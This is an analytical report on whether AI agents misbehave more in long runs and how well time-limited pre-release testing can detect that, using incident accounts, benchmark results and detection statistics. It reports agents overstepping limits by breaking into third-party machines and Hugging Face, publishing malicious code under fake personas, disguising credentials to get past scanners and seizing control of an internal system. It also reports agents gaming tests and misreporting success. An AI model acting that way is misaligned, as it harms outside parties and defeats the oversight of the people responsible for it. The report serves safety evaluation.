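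An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then looked for other routes and eventually broke into a third party's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

We can convert these action numbers into hours only roughly. If Mythos 5's actions were evenly spaced, it settled on its plan between 22 and 75 minutes into the run. But they may not have been. The research model had taken only about 37% of its actions when it discovered, about 24 hours in, that its target was gone, even though no run lasted much longer than 34 hours. Even without exact times, we can say that Mythos 5 chose its harmful course very early and carried it out late, while Opus 4.7 went wrong only near the end.

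The behaviour that started late had identifiable triggers. The research model had lost its target, and Opus 4.7 had run out of ideas and then found a plausible substitute. Both cases fit the threshold pattern. Testers can create such triggers early, for example by switching a machine off in the first minute instead of waiting 24 hours for it to switch itself off. But before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Afterwards it built a simulated one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The auditing software was trying to provoke such actions, so this is not an estimate of how often they would happen in ordinary use. It does suggest that the tendency was easy to find once testers knew which situation to test.

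Mythos 5's judgement also grew worse during its run, with most of the decline in the first 250 actions. Anthropic's researchers went back to many points in the record and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250, the figure was about 15%. The figure fell almost to zero after the scaffold condensed the model's memory at around action 870, but rose to about 40% after another condensation at around action 1,690.

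Reminders lost their effect even faster. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a message restating the limits of the task just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own activity separated the message from the step.

### The records that nobody had examined

The long runs needed to reveal these failures had already taken place, in tests of a kind that Anthropic regularly runs before release. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest of the first three incidents the company found dated from April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and had identified all three by the next day. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

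That search covered 141,006 runs but missed the Opus 4.6 case from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. A wider search through about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity. Finding the January case required someone to read what the tests had already recorded, so more testing time would not have helped much.

Explaining the incidents took longer than finding them. At the end of July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after more experiments, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic needed more than 30 days to reach this diagnosis, even with full access to the models.

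The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed its own incident sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two practice networks. The 19 unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of those runs, between July 25 and July 28, 2026. Nine of the 10 were Mythos 5 runs, out of 43 with that model (about one in five), and the other was one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

These runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. A failure in one run can therefore make failures in others more likely, and a reviewer who only divides the number of failures by the number of runs will miss this.

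In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI's technical paper includes a timeline of this run that extends to 34.5 hours, according to Willison (2026), a software developer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* credits a student in Texas with warning the project's maintainer. The agent was still active and responded by trying to discredit the student from a second fake account.

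AISI's security team became suspicious on July 28, when general network monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the tests, so up to three days passed between the first unauthorised action and the alert.

AISI attributes the overstepping to the agent's persistence and the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain it.

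The break-in that prompted Anthropic's search had lasted longer. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the intrusion lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 actions, with most of the work done in a single day. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), which names GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model as the main participants. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents had built their own message board. The four and a half days cover the whole intrusion, and individual agents may have run for much less time.

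### What testing caught before release

Testing sometimes keeps a model from being released. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

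A tendency to exceed instructions is especially dangerous in a model that people leave to work alone. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to improve most at working without human assistance. The tests caught its tendency to exceed instructions before any customer had left it running overnight.

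The reason these tests succeeded where the earlier ones had failed is less clear. Over the summer, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and, by its own account, strengthened its alignment thresholds. It had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before anyone inside the company can use it, and extended monitoring to full trajectories, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The new tests may have been better at revealing bad behaviour, or OpenAI may have become less willing to accept what they revealed. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been a worse model, with faults that the old tests would have exposed too.

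None of these accounts gives the length of the test runs or how far into a run the deception began. The developer did the review itself, so it could test the model for as long as it liked and decide whether to release it. The case is good evidence that pre-release tests can detect tendencies that matter in long runs, but much weaker evidence that an outside reviewer with a fixed number of days would have detected them.

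### Onset times compared

The table suggests that a test lasting a day or two would have been long enough to expose most of the failures whose timing is known, provided that it contained the right trigger and someone examined the record. But most of these runs ended within a day and a half, so they could not have exposed a failure that takes a week to develop. The table also omits any failure that nobody has noticed.

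| Case | Run length | Onset time | Found before or after release | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model: unauthorised public posting | Not stated | About an hour to find a weakness; time already elapsed not stated | Before, in an internal test | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's long-running model: disguised credential | Not stated | Not stated | Before, in internal use | OpenAI |
| Emergence World: Grok town | Under 4 days | Within 4 days | After | Emergence AI |
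| Emergence World: Gemini town | 15 days | Within the first week, then a steady rate | After | Emergence AI |
| Claude Mythos 5: malicious software | Between about 10 and 34 hours | Plan by action 69 of 1,881; publication at about action 1,400 | After | Anthropic, in a later search of its records |
| Claude Opus 4.7: attack on a company with a similar name | Between about 10 and 34 hours | Action 1,816 of 2,074 | After | Anthropic, in the same search |
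| Anthropic's internal research model | Between about 10 and 34 hours | After its target shut down at 24 hours | Model not released | Anthropic, in the same search |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Between about 10 and 34 hours | Not stated | After | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR |
| AISI tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 34.5 hours in the most serious run | Not stated | During tests of versions not on sale | A student outside AISI; AISI's security team |
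| OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face | Not stated; the intrusion lasted 4.5 days | Not stated | During internal testing | OpenAI learned of it a week later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: deception and exceeding instructions | Not stated | Not stated | Before | OpenAI |

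## Do agents misbehave more as runs get longer, and why?

Agents misbehave more on longer tasks, but there is little evidence that the longer running time causes the misbehaviour. Long tasks also tend to be hard, and agents can cheat on hard tasks within minutes.

Researchers can't easily separate the effects of length and difficulty using records of ordinary use. Agents finish easy tasks quickly, so in most ten-hour runs the task was large or the agent got stuck. If being stuck leads agents to cheat, long runs will contain more cheating even if time itself has no effect. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce looked at 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them and severe misreporting of success in about as many. These averages don't show whether length, difficulty or neither was responsible.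 To find out, an experimenter has to hold the task fixed and vary the length of the run, or hold the length fixed and vary the task.

### More chances to err

The simplest explanation is that a longer run has more steps at which something can go wrong, even if later steps are no riskier than earlier ones. A reviewer can measure this constant rate with short runs. The steady crime count in Emergence World's Gemini town fits this explanation.

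*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) came close to varying run length alone by letting agents keep revising the same program. Its 30 programming tasks range from a text-reading tool of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests, each of which checks one feature, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. Its "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, so an agent that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points.

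More rounds of revision did not remove the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. Each round gave the agent another chance to improve the program, but also to find a change that merely satisfied the visible tests. But the typical gap stayed fairly flat with one method, which always kept the version that had scored best so far.

The measure's name is a little unfair to the agents, because an honest programmer whose components don't fit together would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that incompetence accounts for a good part of them. But some cases were flagrant cheating. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the tests.

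### Harder tasks make shortcuts attractive

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on cheating and task length. Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that resemble technical office work, such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through log files or speeding up a program. Every task has an honest solution, but the set-up also allows shortcuts, as many real test systems do. In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight actions. OpenAI's o3 instead found a folder that belonged to the grading software and copied the answers from it in two actions.

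Thaman joined the tasks into chains of one to seven steps, where later steps needed the results of earlier ones. Each model attempted five chains of each length, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. It rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven.

A constant chance of cheating at each step would have produced a different curve. The average cheating rate in five-step chains was 8.1%, equivalent to a constant chance of about 1.7% per step. At that rate, cheating would have appeared in 3.3% of two-step chains, 6.5% of four-step chains and 11.2% of seven-step chains, without a jump or levelling off.

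Thaman's explanation is that step five is the first step the agent cannot check for itself. In the first four steps it can test its output, for example by counting records or confirming that a file has the right format. At step five, the grader uses data the agent has never seen, or a memory limit that only the grader measures, so the agent can no longer tell whether its honest work is good enough. This would make it more likely to take a shortcut.

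If he is right, a task's structure matters more than its length. A single task with a hidden check might produce as much cheating as a chain of five, and a very long task might produce little if the agent could verify each part. A reviewer with a few days could also repeat the experiment many times, since five tasks at 15 minutes each take at most 75 minutes.

The jump rests on few observations. Thirteen models attempted five chains each at length five, and cheating occurred in 8.1% of those 65 attempts, or about five. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 2.5% and 17%. Thaman reports the jump in all four families of tasks, but five cases are little more than one per family. He also made chains out of much smaller tasks, such as checking the format of email addresses. These showed the same trend at lower rates, averaging 2.3% at five steps. This is slight evidence against his explanation,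 because the hidden checks he describes belong to the larger tasks. A better test would move the hidden check to step two and see whether the jump moved with it.

His comparison of standard and hard tasks is stronger. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, along with decoys, extra hidden checks, and tighter limits on time and memory, but the available shortcuts were the same. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard version.

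| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. The increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be chance if taken alone, but an increase in all 13 models is not. The hard versions had tighter time limits, so longer runs can't explain the difference. The hard versions also had more hidden checks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the agent's inability to verify its work.

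The zeros in the first column are the worrying part for a reviewer, because a test made of standard tasks would have found no misbehaviour by Opus 4.5, and spending more days on the same tasks would not have changed that.

METR's evidence also concerns hard tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours, though an agent might finish such a task in an hour or two. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article on the same research, describes an agent that wrote an exploit designed to erase itself after running, so that a check of the files would not reveal it. METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios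 that had taken such extreme steps to gain lasting power.

METR's 16% is a share of successful runs, which can exaggerate how much hard tasks increase cheating. Suppose an agent cheats its way to success in 4% of all runs, however hard the task. If it also succeeds honestly in 90% of runs on easy tasks, cheating accounts for 4 of every 94 successes, or about 4%. If it succeeds honestly in only 21% of runs on hard tasks, cheating accounts for 4 of every 25, or 16%. Thaman avoids this problem by counting cheating as a share of all attempts, and his rates still rise with difficulty. So agents probably do cheat more on harder tasks, though METR's figure may exaggerate the increase.

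The size of a job seems to matter too. In SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length. No job under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, while some above 25,000 lines reached 100, meaning the program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. But size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues point out that some small programs have parts that interact in difficult ways, while some large ones split easily into separate parts.

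### Do newer models still do it?

The models Thaman tested are now old. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5, and o3 dates from early 2025. Newer tests confirm that cheating is common, but most do not repeat his comparison of long and short chains.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all of them cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in a widely used set of coding tasks, so that software can identify cheating without a human or another model judging it. With automatic detection, an experimenter could run far more than five chains per length.

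The most recent rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

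| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, while moving from standard to hard tasks raised o3's rate by about two-thirds. The choice of model can therefore matter far more than the difficulty of the task, and even a short review should be enough to distinguish a model that cheats in half its runs from one that cheats in 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is harder to extrapolate to a week of unattended work, because Opus 4.5 had an even lower rate on Thaman's standard tasks and still cheated on the hard ones.

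### Persistence after a block

When an agent meets an obstacle, it may give up, report the problem or look for a way around it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases where agents looked for a way around. Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, but most of his cases come from AI developers and independent testers.

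Agents that couldn't find leaked test answers on the web got the test's source code from GitHub and decoded the answers. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub commands during training, its agents tried other commands. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test they were taking.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a similar shift when the only obstacle was an instruction. The study tested 22 models on a set of hacking exercises, first without a rule against cheating and then with increasingly strict ones. The strictest wording cut cheating by about three-quarters. But the agents that still cheated searched less for published solutions and probed the test system more, and four models cheated more when warned.

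OpenAI's paused model took an hour to find the weakness in its sandbox, while Thaman's limit was 15 minutes per task. A limit that short can hide persistence, because reviewers see only what an agent tries first. They may conclude that a block works when the agent merely ran out of time.

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they do, except among OpenAI's models. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with no honest solution, showed the same trend except among Anthropic's models, and SpecBench showed the reverse. A reviewer therefore can't safely predict how much a new model will cheat from how much the last one did.

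### Losing hold of the instructions

An agent may also misbehave because its original instructions have lost their influence. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, devised a test in which a model manages investments for a fictional firm. Its instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit. News stories and emails from colleagues then push it towards a conflicting goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, though nobody orders it to change. The researchers score drift from 0, for none, to 1, for a complete change of goal. When the instructions simply stated a profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 by the end of 30 simulated quarters. Telling the model firmly that profit was its only goal reduced drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5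 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

Another part of the experiment isolates the effect of run length better than most tests do. The agent pursued a temporary goal for a set number of steps, then had to return to its main goal. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agent drifted from its main goal in the final phase, even though the final task was the same. Arike and colleagues suggest that models become more likely to continue an established pattern as the record of their past actions grows.

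Newer models do much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps. The simplest form of drift, in which an agent slowly gives in to pressure, had largely disappeared within a year, at least in runs of this length.

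The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 steps. Several of the models that had resisted the pressure continued the older model's mistakes. Some appeared to recognise the correct goal but still failed to pursue it properly.

Length also mattered in a version of the experiment with a temporary goal, where each model took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after GPT-4o mini should have returned to the main goal. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently recovered fully when the temporary phase had lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32. The other models typically invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings.

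A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the original goal without extended reasoning, but usually switched to the new one when extended reasoning was on.

Some of this may be confusion rather than drift. GPT-5-mini followed its goal much more reliably once the instructions made clear that it had to use the whole budget, including money already invested. A second simulation, set in an emergency room, suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. Thirty steps, even with several actions in each, is short compared with the 1,881 actions that Mythos 5 took in its hacking exercise, so the null result is reassuring about the early part of a long run but provides little evidence about the rest.

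*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used longer runs, of 100 steps, with much simpler tasks. In one, the model had only to keep a number near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. In many trials the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began to fail in consistent ways. They drove a quantity far beyond its useful level, neglected one of two objectives, or repeated their own earlier actions regardless of the results. The context window was far from full, so the failures can't have been caused by earlier text dropping out of it. The paper tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and old, and current models may well handle such tasks easily.

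These experiments suggest that instructions can become less effective in two separate ways. First, a growing record of other behaviour competes with them, which can begin within tens of steps. Anthropic's test with Mythos 5 is consistent with this, since a reminder lost much of its effect after three turns. Second, text is lost when the context window fills, which may happen many times in a run of several days. Neither the investment tests nor BioBlue ran long enough to fill the context window.

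### Steps that look harmless one at a time

A long run gives an agent time to do something forbidden through a series of actions that would each pass inspection. The paused OpenAI model did this when it disguised a credential to get it past a scanner. The problem lies partly in the monitoring. The agent may behave no worse in hour ten than in hour one, but a monitor that judges actions one at a time can miss more combinations of them as the run continues.

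If two actions that are each acceptable can cause harm together, the opportunities for harm grow much faster than the length of the run. Ten actions form 45 pairs, while 1,000 actions form 499,500, so a run 100 times as long has roughly 11,000 times as many pairs. Most pairs are harmless, and an agent that works on unrelated subtasks will produce few dangerous ones.

The idea that longer runs let agents spread a forbidden action over several innocuous steps has the weakest experimental support of the proposed mechanisms. SpecBench offers an analogy, because its agents wrote features that passed their tests separately but failed together. Zhao and colleagues explain that this gap is larger in large programs because the number of connections between parts grows much faster than the number of tests of single features. But a database that gives wrong answers is very different from an agent that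 evades a security control. A direct experiment would give an agent a forbidden goal that it could reach either in one visible action or in several innocuous ones, and vary how far apart the innocuous actions could be.

### Learning to cheat from other agents

Companies increasingly run agents in groups that share files and messages, so agents can copy one another's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming exercises that contained a faulty automatic test. According to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026), the agents had instructions not to get around the test and were allowed to report the fault.

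When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any example to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

The effect also persisted after the example was gone. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

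Most of the experiments planted the first cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception to the pattern. Newsroom America reports that it identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, warnings from agents that followed the rules slowed the spread, but the share of cheats still rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds.

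A reviewer can quickly test whether an agent follows bad examples by planting one for it to read. Testing each agent alone can miss the problem, because agents that rarely cheat by themselves may cheat most of the time alongside other agents. Menon and colleagues' handover experiment suggests that such tests can also miss problems that appear when a model inherits a long record from a weaker one.

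A habit can take much longer to spread through a real organisation. According to Rogero, who cites a talk by the company's staff, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. At first they used it to pass messages and coordinate, and later they gained administrative control of it. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access and fixed the flaws, but within days the agents had found a new way to communicate through the same system. No single run had to last two months, because what one agent left in the shared system remained available to the next.

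### Hours, steps and difficulty

Most of these mechanisms depend on the number of steps, the amount of text or the kind of task. Clock time matters only because it limits how many steps an agent can take. At roughly the rate of Choi's 25-hour run, an agent gets through 100,000 tokens in about 12 minutes. Arike and colleagues' best agent was still following its assigned goal at that length. As models get faster, reviewers and customers will both reach any given step sooner.

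| Mechanism | What brings it on | Does it need a long run by the clock? |
|---|---|---|
| More chances to err | Many steps in total | No; short runs in parallel supply them |
| Harder tasks | Scarce honest solutions, or work the agent can't check | No |
| Persistence | An obstacle and time for repeated attempts | Sometimes; an hour was enough for OpenAI's model |
| Competition from past behaviour | A long record that conflicts with the instructions | Not to begin; tens of steps were enough for some models |
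| Loss of text from memory | A full context window | Often hours; days for repeated losses |
| Harmless steps that add up | Related actions spread across a run | Depends how far apart the actions are |
| Influence from other agents | Sight of another agent's misconduct | Not for one agent; possibly weeks for a large group |

Some triggers come from outside the agent, like the practice machine that switched itself off after 24 hours, so a faster model won't reach them sooner. An agent that watches a mailbox may not see a suspicious invoice until day 20, and one that manages a project may have to wait a week for a colleague's reply.

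## How much can thirty days of testing show?

In 30 days, reviewers can be almost certain to see a misbehaviour that has a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing each hour. If the chance starts near zero and rises during a run, the same amount of testing may not reveal it unless reviewers spend most of the 30 days on a few very long runs. The calculations below illustrate this with invented numbers, because there is little evidence on how the risk changes over hundreds of hours.

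### A few long runs or many short ones

Suppose reviewers carry out *n* independent runs, each lasting *L* hours. Let *p* be the chance that the model misbehaves at some point in a run:

*p* = 1 − exp(−(*L*/*T*)^*k*)

Engineers use this formula, called the Weibull distribution, to predict when machine parts will fail. *T* is the run length, in hours, at which about 63% of runs will include the misbehaviour. The exponent *k* determines how the risk changes during a run. If *k* is 1, every hour is equally risky. If *k* is 3, the risk per hour grows with the square of the time elapsed, so hour 100 is about 100 times as risky as hour 10.

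Reviewers also have to notice the misbehaviour. If they notice it in a fraction *d* of the runs where it occurs, their chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *dp*)^*n*

The table gives this chance for a budget of 10,000 agent-hours and *T* = 1,000 hours. Every column uses *d* = 1 (reviewers notice every case) except the last, which uses *d* = 0.5 (they notice half).

| How reviewers divide the budget | Shortest calendar time | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 3, *d* = 0.5 |
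|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of 10 hours | 10 hours | Over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 runs of 100 hours | About 4 days | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 35 runs of 288 hours | 12 days | Over 99.9% | 95% | 57% | 34% |
| 20 runs of 500 hours | About 21 days | Over 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 70% |

If the risk is constant, it doesn't matter how the total running time is divided into runs, and reviewers with enough computers could finish in ten hours. With *k* = 3, making each run ten times as long multiplies the expected number of cases by about 100 for the same total running time, as long as cases remain rare.

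Reviewers who used only 10-hour runs would need 2.5 million of them to match the 92% chance that 20 long runs provide when *k* is 3. Claude Opus 4.7's 14-hour reconstruction of gotree cost about $18 an hour. At that price, the 20 long runs would cost roughly $180,000 and the short ones about $450 million.

The 288-hour runs are the longest that fit into a 14-day window with two days left for analysis. Shortening the window from 30 days to 14 therefore cuts the chance of detecting a behaviour with *k* = 3 from 92% to 57%, even with the same number of agent-hours. The shorter window makes almost no difference for a behaviour with constant risk.

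These percentages depend heavily on *T*, which reviewers won't know in advance. If *T* were 5,000 hours instead of 1,000, even the 20 long runs would have only about a 2% chance of showing a behaviour with *k* = 3. Customers might still see it, because a million week-long runs would produce about 38 cases.

Every row of the table would be zero for a behaviour that can't begin before hour 600. An ordinary run in a 30-day window can last at most 720 hours, and a run of that length would leave no time to read the results.

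### One case is hard to interpret

The 92% in the table is the chance of seeing at least one case. On average, the 20 long runs would include only two or three cases, too few to tell whether the risk rises.

Suppose two 500-hour runs go wrong, both in their second half. If *k* is 3, about 87% of first cases fall in the second half of a run, so both would fall there about 75% of the time. If the risk is constant but the overall rate is the same, both would fall there about 23% of the time. The observation favours rising risk over constant risk by roughly three to one, which is weak evidence.

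The difference affects what the developer should do next. If the risk rises steeply, limiting runs to 100 hours would remove nearly all of it, because only about 1 run in 1,000 would go wrong by then. If the risk is constant, customers who start five 100-hour runs instead of one 500-hour run would see about as many cases as before. A reviewer therefore needs many more cases to recommend such a limit than to show that the behaviour exists.

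### What a clean result allows

Surgeons have a similar problem when they try a new operation and none of the patients has complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended a simple formula that statisticians call the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*.

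The formula gives the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

If reviewers do 300 runs and see no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, customers who start 100,000 similar runs would see about 1,000 cases. The problem could also appear in a much smaller deployment. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, point out that after no events in *n* patients, it is quite possible to see three in the next *n*.

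If reviewers notice only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 2%. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, they would need 300,000 clean runs, even with perfect detection.

The rule also applies only to runs like the ones in the test. A thousand clean runs of 10 hours put the rate of misbehaviour below about 0.3% per 10-hour run. If the risk per hour is constant, a 500-hour run, which is 50 times as long, could still have a 14% chance of misbehaviour. If the risk might rise during a run, the clean runs put no limit on the rate in 500-hour runs.

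A further assumption is that the runs are independent, but many aren't. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of fairly similar tasks. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to have the same result. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

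If misbehaviour follows the same pattern, a model may cheat nearly always in one situation and never in most others. The upper limit after a thousand clean runs would then be 0.3% only if each run tested a different situation. If each family counts as a single situation, the limit is 3/80, or almost 4%. Reviewers who can do only 1,000 runs should therefore prefer 1,000 different tasks to a few tasks repeated many times, at least when looking for rare behaviour.

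### Forecasting behaviour nobody has seen

The only fact the rule of three uses about each run is whether the model misbehaved. A reviewer who also knows how close the model came to misbehaving can conclude more from the same runs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind for single answers. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas customers send billions a day. For each query, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would produce a given harmful answer, even if it didn't do so in the test. They called this the elicitation probability.

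They then converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. At the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the worst query's risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

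Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, an estimate is much more informative than a clean result alone. If a developer learned that the worst query in a large deployment would probably produce a harmful answer 1 time in 20, they could act before any customer sent that query.

The method would be harder to apply to long runs. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the model's probability of writing one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute. A long run can go wrong in many ways, so reviewers would have to repeat each starting situation many times and count the failures. Repeating 900 situations 100 times each, in 10-hour runs, would take 900,000 agent-hours and cost about $16 million at the gotree rate.

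The forecasts also assume that test queries and customers' queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if the tests last 10 hours and the customers' runs last 200. Reviewers could use the method to extrapolate from a thousand 10-hour runs to a million runs of the same length, but not to 200-hour runs.

### How many rounds fit

To test a repair, reviewers have to repeat their runs on the changed model. If each run takes seven days and the analysis takes two, they can complete three rounds in 30 days but only one in 14.

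Three rounds is optimistic because it leaves no time for the developer to change the model between rounds. If each change takes four days, the second round ends on day 22 and a third would end on day 35. Two days is also short for analysis, since Anthropic took more than a month to explain its models' attacks on real organisations.

Reviewers need both long runs and several rounds of testing, but these compete for the same 30 days. One round of 500-hour runs takes almost 23 days including analysis, which leaves too little time for a second.

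Even a successful second round is weaker evidence of a fix than it seems. If 5 of 20 runs go wrong, the developer changes the model, and none of the next 20 go wrong, the true rate after the change could still be as high as 14%, according to the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates. The change might have fixed the problem, or it might only have cut a rate of 25% roughly in half.

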